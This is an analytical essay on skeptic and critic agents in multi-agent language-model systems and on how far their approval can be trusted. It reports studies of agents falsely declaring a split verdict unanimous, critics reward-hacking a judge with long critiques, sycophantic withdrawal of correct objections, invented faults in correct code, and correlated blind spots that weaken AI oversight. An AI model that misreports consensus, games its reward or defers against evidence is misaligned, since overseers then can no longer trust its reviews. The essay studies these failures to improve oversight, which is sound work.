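Ersoz suggests that heavy training on human feedback makes GPT-4o rigid. But GPT-4o also readily changes exam answers, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experiment can't isolate the cause because it used only two models and three runs per condition, and little is public about GPT-4o's training. Asking the jurors to weigh all the evidence fairly and update their positions tripled Llama's vote changes, from 2.0 to 6.0 per run, but had no effect on GPT-4o.

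In some juries, particularly those running on Llama, an agent, often the foreman, also declared the verdict unanimous and wrote an ending to the scene while the votes were still split. The lone dissenter could stay in role throughout and still appear in the transcript as part of a consensus. The clinic therefore needs to check the skeptic agent's own last verdict, especially if another agent writes the final report.

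### Playing the part without doing the job

An agent can also appear to keep its role while neglecting its duties. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking an agent about its persona before and during a conversation. A program turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the drift score rises as later answers move away from the first ones. A skeptic agent might answer in round five that its job is to find faults, and receive a score showing no drift, without having found the fault in the backup.

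Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested role integrity, their term for whether an agent still carries out its role's responsibilities when it acts on material from subordinates. Eight recent models played three senior roles, and the researchers altered the material to reveal whether the agent had done its job.

Agents in the role of conference chair decided whether to accept scientific papers. For each paper, three vague reviews argued against the real conference's decision and one detailed review argued for it. Although the chairs had the full paper, they followed the vague majority in 20% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Some would have disagreed with the real decision even without the reviews. Adding the reviews raised agreement with the vague majority by an average of 17 percentage points over decisions based on the paper alone. The increase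 was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3.

In a simulated court, researchers put a false procedural fact into one lawyer's argument and left the correct fact in the record. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error as fact, but with a basic prompt, just 9% pointed it out and rejected it. A judge can write a sound ruling without mentioning every mistake, but a skeptic agent fails at its main task if it notices a mistake and doesn't mention it.

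Agents that wrote parliamentary reports often left out the limits that witnesses had placed on their own evidence, such as a small sample. With a basic prompt, 20% to 65% of the claims they cited appeared without either of their two stated limits. Human readers disagreed about when a limit was missing, and their individual rates on a sample ranged from 14% to 85%. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than as absolute rates.

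Listing the role's duties in the prompt helped. Chairs followed the vague majority in 28% of cases on average, down from 48%, and judges corrected the false fact in 25% of rulings. But the instructions also made chairs less likely to follow a majority of detailed reviews that agreed with the real decision. Agreement with that majority fell from 99% to 91% on average, and from 99% to 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A prompt that makes a skeptic agent more independent may therefore also lead it to reject some good designs.

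Xie and colleagues wrote the subordinates' material in advance, so no agent could answer questions or defend its work. The failures came from how the senior agents read that material. The clinic's skeptic agent could make the same mistakes in round one, before the design agent replies.

### When a skeptic agent should concede

An instruction to oppose a plan can mean that a skeptic agent must make the best case against the plan whatever its merits, as a defence lawyer does for a client, or that the agent must look for faults and report what it finds, as a building inspector does. If the plan is sound, the agent has to keep arguing against it under the first reading but approve it under the second.

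An agent can honestly argue one side if everyone knows that the argument isn't a verdict. In their essay experiment, Keramati and colleagues instructed the Skeptic not to give a score. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) assigns the verdict to an adjudicator that writes no arguments, holds no belief of its own and has no access to the debaters' personas. A skeptic agent in such a system can keep attacking a good plan without misleading anyone about the plan's quality.

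The clinic's skeptic agent both argues against the plan and ends the deliberation by approving it. If it must always stay in role, it will object even after the staff have restored the backup, timed the restoration and set an hour for going back to the old database. If it can leave the role at any time, a polite reply might be enough to stop it objecting.

A high role-fidelity score is therefore a poor target for the skeptic agent. Suppose the clinic's builder looks at the last round of 100 reviews, where the plan still has a serious fault in 60 and the design agent has fixed it in the other 40. These invented results compare three skeptic agents.

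| Skeptic agent | Still objects to a faulty plan (of 60) | Still objects to a fixed plan (of 40) | Role fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 60 | 40 | 100% |
| Usually judges correctly | 54 | 4 | 58% |
| Gives way at random | 35 | 23 | 58% |

The agent that always objects has perfect role fidelity, but its objections don't help the clinic tell a faulty plan from a fixed one. The other two agents have the same score, although one can usually tell good plans from bad ones and the other can't. The builder has to look at the two middle columns separately, and someone has to find out which plans still had a fault.

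In Dietrich's results, the critic's 0% on statements it rated as largely plausible or verified counts as a complete loss of role, but an honest inspector should decline to attack a true statement. The critic's mistake was to argue for the statement instead of just reporting that it had found no fault. The Hegemon's votes are similarly ambiguous, because a high rate of votes against could come from careful opposition or from rejecting almost everything.

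A concession may not reflect the model's own assessment either. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had given in to a majority and found they still represented their original premise. A skeptic agent might write that the plan looks solid while the model still represents the backup as untested. Reading out these internal answers didn't reliably make group decisions more accurate, so the clinic can't simply use them in place of the written verdict. It can still check whether the plan or the evidence changed before the skeptic agent conceded.

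## Criticism that changes nothing

In performed skepticism, the skeptic agent may sound severe without naming a fault, or it may name faults the plan doesn't have. It may also raise a sound objection that has no effect because the design agent acknowledges it but leaves the plan unchanged.

Uptake, whether a valid objection leads to a change in the design, is more informative than the number of objections:

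$$\text{uptake} = \frac{\text{valid objections that lead to a change in the design}}{\text{valid objections}}$$

Somebody has to remove empty and false objections before calculating either number. A change may also fail to fix the problem. For example, the design agent might respond to the objection by adding a second backup that nobody has tested.

### Hostile replies, unchanged answers

Qian had committees of models debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Each turn was friendly, hostile or neutral in tone. Qian instructed members to seek common ground in friendly turns, and to stress-test each position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason in hostile ones. Neutral turns used the ordinary debate prompt. Qian then examined the debates in five layers, A to E.

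Layer A is the label a member gives its own reply. The table shows percentages of replies in two-member debates, where each pair came from a committee of three.

| Committee | Friendly: strongly agree | Hostile: strongly agree | Hostile: leaning agree | Hostile: leaning disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 12.0 |
| Three different GPT-5.6 models | 81.0 | 19.3 | 57.7 | 23.0 |
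| Models from three developers | 70.7 | 9.7 | 46.0 | 43.7 |

With the three-member debates included, strong agreement ranged from 64.7% to 92.4% under neutral instructions, from 70.7% to 96.3% under friendly ones, and from 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Only 9 of 7,797 replies were labeled "strongly disagree". Among copies of one model, the hostile instruction mostly turned strong agreement into qualified agreement, which suggests that a skeptic agent may rarely reject a proposal from a design agent that uses the same model.

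Layer B checks whether the text of each reply matches the label the member gave it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from outside the committees, rated each reply without seeing its label or tone. Its ratings matched the labels in 81.8–92.2% of cases. Where they differed, the text often expressed more agreement than the label. Between 19.1% and 27.7% of the replies labeled "leaning agree" read as strong agreement. Gemini rated only how far a reply agreed, so this layer can't distinguish a sound objection from an empty one.

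Layer C tracks whether a member changes its own answer from turn to turn. Members switched options in 4.1–5.2% of comparisons, and the switches were concentrated where a member strongly agreed with a partner's pushback. Members that agreed this strongly switched every time in the committees of GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in the mixed committees, although each group contained only 16 to 20 such turns. Members that kept disagreeing after pushback switched at most 3.1% of the time.

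An argument can also weaken a position without overturning it, which is what layer D measures. Qian could read token probabilities for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. After pushback, the probability of the option a model already held rose by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling. In a second probe, each model rated its earlier position text from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), once after the partner's argument and once after neutral filler of about the same length. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of rating *k*, the effect of the argument is

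$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{argument}} - \mu_{\text{filler}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_{k=1}^{7} k\,p(k)$$

When the partner disagreed and the member disagreed in return, Qwen's expected rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument, while Inkling's was 6.97 and 6.84. So the content of the criticism affected Qwen, which kept its conclusion but endorsed its reasons a little less.

For layer E, the study compared each member's first answer with its last. The option was the same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, and the longer three-member debates produced no more change than the two-member ones.

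The supplementary test, in which one member had private instructions to oppose its partner, gave much the same result. The partners leaned toward disagreement in 76.0% of their replies, up from 25.7% in the ordinary debates, but they changed their option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

This is good evidence that an instruction to be critical changes what an agent writes far more than what its partner concludes. It doesn't show that the partners were wrong to keep their answers, since opinion questions have no right answer and an agent could keep its answer out of stubbornness or good judgement. Many pairs had probably chosen the same answer before the debate, given how readily they agreed under neutral instructions, and an agent has little reason to abandon an answer that its critic shares.

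The reasoning can also improve while the chosen option stays the same. On the university question, Terra and Inkling both rejected the claim about boys. Terra, under a hostile instruction, attacked two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its position. Under Layer E, this counts as no change. In the clinic's review, such a change could be the whole benefit, since the staff would still move the records that weekend but would rehearse the restore first. Unlike the committee members, a design agent is also instructed to revise its work.

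### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred view because it is their job. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely held the minority view, and measured the quantity and quality of the resulting solutions. Sincere dissent led to better results whether the devil's advocate's real view was unknown, known to oppose the assigned position, or even known to match it. In an earlier study, devil's advocates had mainly prompted people to reinforce the view they started with.

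The objections themselves don't explain the difference. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant read prewritten arguments about compensation that seemed to come from other people. Two of the others favoured a low sum, as the participant did. In the conditions with dissent, a third argued for a high one, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that real disagreement stimulates the listener's own thinking, and that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

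A skeptic agent resembles a devil's advocate because it objects on instruction. But the result in humans depends on what listeners believe about the dissenter, and a design agent may not be told that the skeptic was instructed to object. In Qian's test the order to oppose was private, so an announced role cannot explain why the partners kept their answers. Nemeth and colleagues also measured the solutions people produced after hearing dissent, whereas the clinic needs the design agent to fix a particular fault.

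The comparison may apply better to the work behind an objection. Nemeth describes an investment firm that, after choosing a stock, has someone spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about them. In Behavioral Scientist, she likens this to a clone of authentic dissent. This is an observation about one firm, not an experiment. Still, although a builder can't make a skeptic agent sincere, they can require it to work out a detailed case against the plan instead of making a few remarks.

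The sincerity effect would be easy to test on models. The builder could tell the design agent that an objection came from a reviewer required to object to every plan, or that the same objection came from a reviewer free to approve, and compare how often the agent changes the plan in each case.

### Objections to faults that aren't there

Some prompts practically require an agent to raise false objections to a sound plan. *RedDebate* (2025) instructs its "devil" agent to always disagree with its targets, whether or not they are correct, and to point out weaknesses even if they are "minor or speculative".

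A request for harshness can affect an agent's criticism even when it isn't part of the agent's role. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed a sound business argument with and without a saved note from an earlier conversation in which a student had asked for brutal critique. The model asserted a flaw with each of ten such notes, but in none of ten runs without one. It praised the argument for wisely rejecting a false dichotomy when there was no note, and called the same move a straw man when there was.

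Jin and Chen (2026) measured false objections on a larger scale in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* Five models read a short description of what a program should do, then decided whether the code met it. For each task, the models saw a correct program and one with a bug, and they couldn't run either. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no. The table gives the percentage of correct programs each model rejected under the three prompts, in that order.

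| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0 | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1 | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3 |

Every model rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest. On HumanEval, the number of buggy programs GPT-4o accepted fell from four to zero, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120. The longest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have informed the verdict. The prompt's mention of a fix may suggest to the model that the code needs one.

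Few of the invented faults were trivial. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 reasons for rejecting correct code and found that 48.2% were claims of faulty logic, often without an example on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the description didn't contain, 13.2% on a supposed error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code should have "at most"), and 11.7% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A false objection to the clinic's plan would therefore probably look serious, such as a demand that the database stay available all weekend when nobody had asked for that.

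These figures probably overstate the problem for a current skeptic agent. The models are older, and some rejections scored as errors may have been reasonable responses to a vague description. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports far lower rates with newer models. Critics in that study objected to correct answers in 0.8–1.7% of cases on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 3.0–10.7% on programming problems. When critics invented an objection to code, they typically traced the program step by step and got a step wrong, an error that looks convincing to anyone who doesn't run the program.

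The critics in that study were allowed to agree with a solution, and the prompt for the programming tasks included a warning that they would lose if they disputed a correct one. This may have reduced false objections, though the tasks and models differ too much from Jin and Chen's for a direct comparison. The critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers.

The same trade-off appears in engineering, which is closer to the clinic's problem. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, built 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing a value or assumption. They retested four models with a prompt that let them answer "flawed" and asked them to identify the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three solved fewer of the valid ones.

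Training can have a stronger effect than a prompt. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which a generator solved mathematics problems, a critic attacked the solutions and a weaker model judged. The critic's reward was 1 − *r*, where *r* was the generator's reward, so the critic lost whenever the judge accepted a solution, even a correct one. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured length. Since the model started out solving roughly two-thirds of such problems, many of those wins must have come against correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic too little room for some explanations. With the limit in place, training against a critic gave more accurate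 solutions than training with the judge alone. A critic rewarded for objecting can therefore be useful, but it needs something to stop it from winning with bad objections.

### Sound objections that go nowhere

A skeptic agent that rarely raises a false alarm can still have little influence. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising criticism on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In the pipeline design, a planner breaks up the problem, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer passes it or sends it back with advice. In the broadcast design, three peers discuss a shared answer and must all approve it before submission. Every agent ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120b.

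| Measure | Pipeline with a reviewer | Three peers |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was the more precise critic, but about two-thirds of its useful critiques did not change the answer. In one case, the reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. When its first answer was wrong, the executor neglected the available critique in 48.8% of cases, tried to correct the answer and failed in 40.2%, and succeeded in 11.0%. The peers neglected critique in 26.2% of such cases and corrected the answer in 25.7%.

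Precision covers only the warnings a reviewer gives, not the errors it doesn't mention, so a cautious reviewer can score well by flagging only obvious ones.

Some of the gap in uptake comes from the rules rather than from how the agents weighed criticism. A peer that objects can withhold approval, but the executor receives the reviewer's advice as a separate note and can keep its answer. The freedom to ignore criticism also helps the pipeline resist false alarms better. The clinic's design agent has the same freedom unless an unresolved objection blocks the plan.

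Requiring the design agent to respond to every objection may not help. When Yang and colleagues tested a version of this by making the executor acknowledge each critique, neglect rose from 48.8% to 79.2%, and the share of useful critiques that changed the answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%. Final accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could acknowledge a critique without changing its answer.

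Putting the advice directly into the executor's working context worked better than forced acknowledgement and reached 86.3% accuracy, slightly above the original pipeline. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that criticism has more effect when it is delivered more directly. But the executor changed its answer after only 22.7% of useful critiques, a lower uptake than in the original pipeline. This weakens the case that the peers did better mainly because of higher uptake. In a smaller repeat with Gemma 3, the peers again had far higher uptake (74.2% against 9.2%), but the overall ranking of the designs changed. Uptake is worth measuring because even a precise critic may rarely change the executor's answer, but it doesn't show which arrangement gives the best results.

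### Most of the measurable change comes from the first critique

*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* studied hypothesis-writing agents and labeled how the proposer replied to each of the critic's 332 demands. The proposer rarely ignored a demand outright: it conceded 61%, answered 27%, partly addressed 9% and dropped 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the proposer and the critic. The labels describe only replies, however, and an agent can concede a point without changing its work, as the executor that acknowledged critique without acting on it did.

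The researchers therefore also compared the finished hypotheses, each of which explained an unexpected laboratory finding as a chain of biological steps. They kept the opening hypotheses fixed and reran the rest of the process with zero, one or five rounds of critique. Another model judged whether matching hypotheses from two runs described the same mechanism. Even identical settings can give different results, so the study subtracted the divergence between reruns with the same number of rounds:

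$$\Delta(K,K') = \bar D_{K,K'} - \bar D^{\,\text{within}}_{K,K'}$$

Here *D̄* is the average share of matched hypotheses with different mechanisms, first between runs with *K* and *K′* rounds, then between reruns with the same number of rounds. Going from zero rounds to one added 34.5 percentage points of divergence, and going from one to five added another 1.3.

This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that, in the pairings where debate helped, removing the later speeches left 94–99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged. If the clinic can run only one careful round, it should probably be the first.

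The 1.3 points don't show that the later rounds left the hypotheses unchanged. Reruns without critique always arrived at the same mechanisms, while reruns with one round of critique differed from each other in 58–76% of matched pairs. If the subtracted average gives both depths equal weight, it is about a third, and a hypothesis with one round of critique differed from its uncriticised version in roughly two-thirds of cases, about as often as two criticised versions differed from each other. The first critique apparently changed the hypotheses a lot, but not reliably in the same way. With so much variation between reruns, rounds two to five could have rewritten a good deal without raising the 1.3-point figure.

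The study also could not establish whether any of the changes were improvements, because nobody yet knew the true mechanisms. The judging model was also insensitive to small edits. When the researchers deliberately replaced a middle step in the chain, the model labelled the result a different mechanism only 13% of the time. A similar judge might rate a migration plan as unchanged after a rehearsed restore was added, even though the skeptic agent had asked for the rehearsal. The clinic would learn more from a list that pairs each objection with the sentence of the plan that changed because of it, with a blank wherever nothing changed.

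## What the skeptic's approval is worth as evidence

The clinic's manager is unlikely to get a list like that. The manager will probably read just one line in the final report, that the skeptic agent has no remaining objections, and must decide how much this lowers the probability of a serious flaw. That depends on how often the skeptic agent ends up with no objections to flawed plans compared with sound ones.

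### From silence to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines those two rates with the chance of a flaw before the review:

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{P(\text{flaw})\,P(\text{approval} \mid \text{flaw})}{P(\text{flaw})\,P(\text{approval} \mid \text{flaw}) + P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{approval} \mid \text{sound})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 designs have a serious flaw, and that on first look the skeptic agent objects to 70% of the flawed designs and 20% of the sound ones. It then has no objection to 90 flawed designs and 560 sound ones. The chance that a design is flawed is 30% before the skeptic looks at it, about 14% (90/650) if the skeptic doesn't object, and 60% (210/350) if it does.

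The two agents then talk. The calculation leaves out repairs for now, so we assume the design agent defends every design without changing it. A sycophantic skeptic agent withdraws 60% of its correct objections and 80% of its mistaken ones. A sounder one also withdraws 80% of its mistaken objections, but only 10% of its correct ones.

| | First look | After sycophantic talk | After sound talk |
|---|---|---|---|
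| Approved designs (flawed / sound) | 90 / 560 | 216 / 672 | 111 / 672 |
| Chance of a flaw after approval | 14% | 24% | 14% |
| Designs with an objection (flawed / sound) | 210 / 140 | 84 / 28 | 189 / 28 |
| Chance of a flaw after an objection | 60% | 75% | 87% |

The sycophantic skeptic agent's final approval lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 24%. The clinic would have learned more from the agent's first reaction. Among the approved designs, 14% are flawed in the 650 cases where the agent never objected, compared with 53% in the 238 cases where it objected and then withdrew the objection. If a report gives only the final verdict, readers can't tell which group the plan belongs to.

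Sycophancy damages approvals more than objections because every correct objection the skeptic agent withdraws becomes a mistaken approval. If it withdrew objections at random, the rest would still be right 60% of the time, however few remained. Its approvals would become less reliable as it withdrew more, and if it withdrew every objection, its approval would leave the chance of a flaw at 30%, the same as before the review.

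Surviving objections lose value only if the skeptic agent gives up correct objections more readily than mistaken ones. This could happen, because in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, agents that were the only ones with a right answer gave it up somewhat more often than agents that were the only ones with a wrong answer accepted a correction. If the skeptic agent withdrew 80% of its correct objections and 60% of its mistaken ones, a surviving objection would mean a 43% chance of a flaw, which is lower than when the agent first raised it.

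Sound deliberation makes the surviving objections much stronger evidence of a flaw, but it doesn't improve approvals. In this model, deliberation never uncovers the 90 flaws that the skeptic agent missed, so withdrawing correct objections can only add flawed designs to those approved. The benefit is that deliberation clears mistaken objections from 112 sound designs, so the clinic can take the remaining objections seriously.

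Now suppose the design agent fixes half of the flaws that the skeptic agent correctly names, and the skeptic agent then approves the repaired designs. That leaves 195 of the 1,000 designs flawed. If the skeptic agent withdraws 60% of its correct objections to the unrepaired designs, an approved design has a 16% chance of a flaw. Repairs account for most of the drop from the original 30%, because they lower the chance to 19.5% before the manager reads the verdict.

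### A second skeptic with the same blind spots

A cautious builder might add another skeptic agent. If each one misses a share *m* of the flaws, and the misses have correlation *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if both agents miss exactly the same flaws), then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

The first term is the probability that two independent skeptics both miss a flaw. The second is the covariance of their misses, treated as yes-or-no events with the same probability, and measures how much more often the misses coincide than they would by chance. With *m* = 0.3, the share of flaws that both skeptics miss is 9% if they are independent and about 22% if *r* is 0.6.

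The last column of the table comes from applying Bayes' rule again, assuming the agents' mistaken objections are as correlated as their misses.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss a flaw | Second misses what the first missed | Chance of a flaw if both are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 44% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 58% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 72% | 11% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 14% |

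One silent skeptic already lowered the chance to 14%. A second lowers it by another three percentage points if its correlation with the first is 0.6, or by eight if the two are independent.

The same formula applies to the clinic's original pair. A design agent presumably removes the faults it recognises before it submits a plan, so the remaining faults are ones it missed. If the skeptic agent's misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the design agent's, it will miss 72% of those faults, not 30%. When it raises no objection at first look, the chance of a flaw then falls from 30% to only about 28%, even if it never gives way to anyone. Training the sycophancy out of such a skeptic agent would do little to make its approvals better evidence.

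### How often models make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives the most direct recent estimate of *r*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which response was better in 400 pairs from RewardBench, each with a known preferred response. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The joint-miss formula gives nearly the same multiple, 7.4, for a miss rate of 8%.

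Some of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three judges erred independently on another 4% of pairs, the judges' errors would appear to correlate at about 0.46 because they all rejected the same wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues flipped labels at random and found little change, but they tested this on ten weaker judges (five open models, each run with two prompt styles), which err much more often. They also adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the open models, and the correlation among frontier models barely changed. A value of 0.6 is therefore at the upper end of what the evidence supports for two strong models. The average correlation among the ten open-model judges was 0.21.

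A common way to express the loss is the effective number of judges. For *n* judges with average correlation *r̄*, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

The three frontier models count as 1.4 independent judges, and the ten judges made from five open models count as about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues warn that this effective number measures independent information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. On RewardBench, a mix of frontier and open models had the highest effective number, 3.8, but the three frontier models alone were right more often (93.3% against 91.5%).

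Unanimous approval deserves particular caution. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and at their average correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above 2.6. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity was still some evidence of correctness, since the panel's accuracy over all 1,000 items was 72.0%.

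Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and counted the answer most of 100 annotators chose as correct. Some of the shared errors are therefore defensible minority readings. But the effective number was also about two on RewardBench, where the panel was far more accurate.

The figure is higher still in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, so part of the difference may be due to different questions. Unexpected events also raise the correlation, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

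Code is closer to the clinic's problem because a program, like a migration plan, has to work. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems in five languages. The programs often failed on the same inputs even when their structure differed. Majority voting gained less than half of what independent failures would predict, and no combination of models beat the best single one. Voting can't produce a correct answer for an input on which every program fails, and Chen (2026) examines this kind of limit for 67 frontier models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. But writing a faulty program differs from overlooking a fault in someone else's, so a skeptic agent's misses could be more or less correlated than these failures.

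### When the critic would have made the same mistake

A shared weakness does the most harm if it leads both agents to the same wrong answer, because the skeptic agent then takes the design agent's mistake as confirmation of its own view. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions when both were wrong. They did so 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

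Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A skeptic agent weaker than its design agent might therefore object to the best parts of a plan and approve mistakes that both agents make.

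Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias in judges that marked written answers from their own knowledge. They measured how similar two models are with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here *c* is the probability that both models pick the same option, and the chance value is the agreement rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy. For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42.

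Goel and colleagues found that, across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Similar models also tended to be more accurate, but the link remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that found a similar result for judges that depend more strongly on the model they are judging.

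The bias is worst when a model reviews itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected six models' wrong answers to medical image questions and had each model check all the answers without being told which model wrote them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even after adjustment for how lenient the checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. The clinic's pair is in this position if both agents run on the same model.

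The skeptic's system prompt may do little to make it differ from the design agent. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) gave three copies of one Qwen model different roles, including a skeptical verifier, for 100 school mathematics problems. The numerical representations of their outputs had an average similarity of 0.888, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. Any three solutions to the same problem will have a lot in common, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the copies' mistakes would be.

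Models from different developers don't necessarily make different mistakes either. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same error correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma model and a Qwen model. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

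Two agents can have a high miss rate without sharing blind spots. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) notes that a checker will also miss most errors if it approves everything, or if it is much weaker than the model it checks, because a strong model's errors tend to be subtle. The clinic could distinguish these cases by giving the skeptic agent faulty plans from several models. A skeptic that shared the design agent's blind spots would miss more errors in that agent's plans than in the others, whereas one that approved everything would miss errors in all of them.

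### Agreement that feeds on itself

The joint-miss formula assumes that the two skeptic agents read the plan separately. If they also read each other's verdicts, their agreement can grow without any new evidence.

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analyse this with a model in which an agent first infers a concept, roughly a reading of the task, and then writes a reply that fits it. After seeing a task *x* and replies *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the agent's weight on a concept θ is

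$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Each reply shifts the skeptic agent's odds, whether or not it contains independent information. Suppose the skeptic initially favours "this move is irreversible" over "this move is routine" by four to one, and a message calling the move routine is twice as likely if the move is routine as if it is irreversible. Two such messages make the odds even. After five, the skeptic favours "routine" by eight to one, although all five may come from copies of one model repeating the same assumption.

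Estornell and Liu prove that when agents are identical, the chance that another round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the group grows. They also prove that expected final accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. Their proofs assume that the task and the replies affect an agent's answer only through the concept it infers, and the first result concerns very large groups. For a pair, that result gives reason to suspect, but does not predict, that repeated messages have too much influence.

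*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that debate removed almost all disagreement within one round, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. An extra verification vote could correct errors if it replaced a ballot before the debate, but it had no effect afterwards. Xie and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He and colleagues in which correlated errors let a majority suppress a correct minority. Some collective errors don't start with the individual models. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports biases that arise through debate about investments and when models act as judges. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) finds that interaction can magnify, create or reverse the biases of single agents.

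### Herding

An agent can follow others without being sycophantic. Suppose two skeptic agents have the illustrative rates used earlier, make independent errors, and object only if they consider a flaw more likely than not. The second agent learns that the first has approved the plan, which puts the chance of a flaw at 14%. It then finds something that looks like a fault. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 36%, still below 50%, so the second agent approves, as it would have if it had found nothing.

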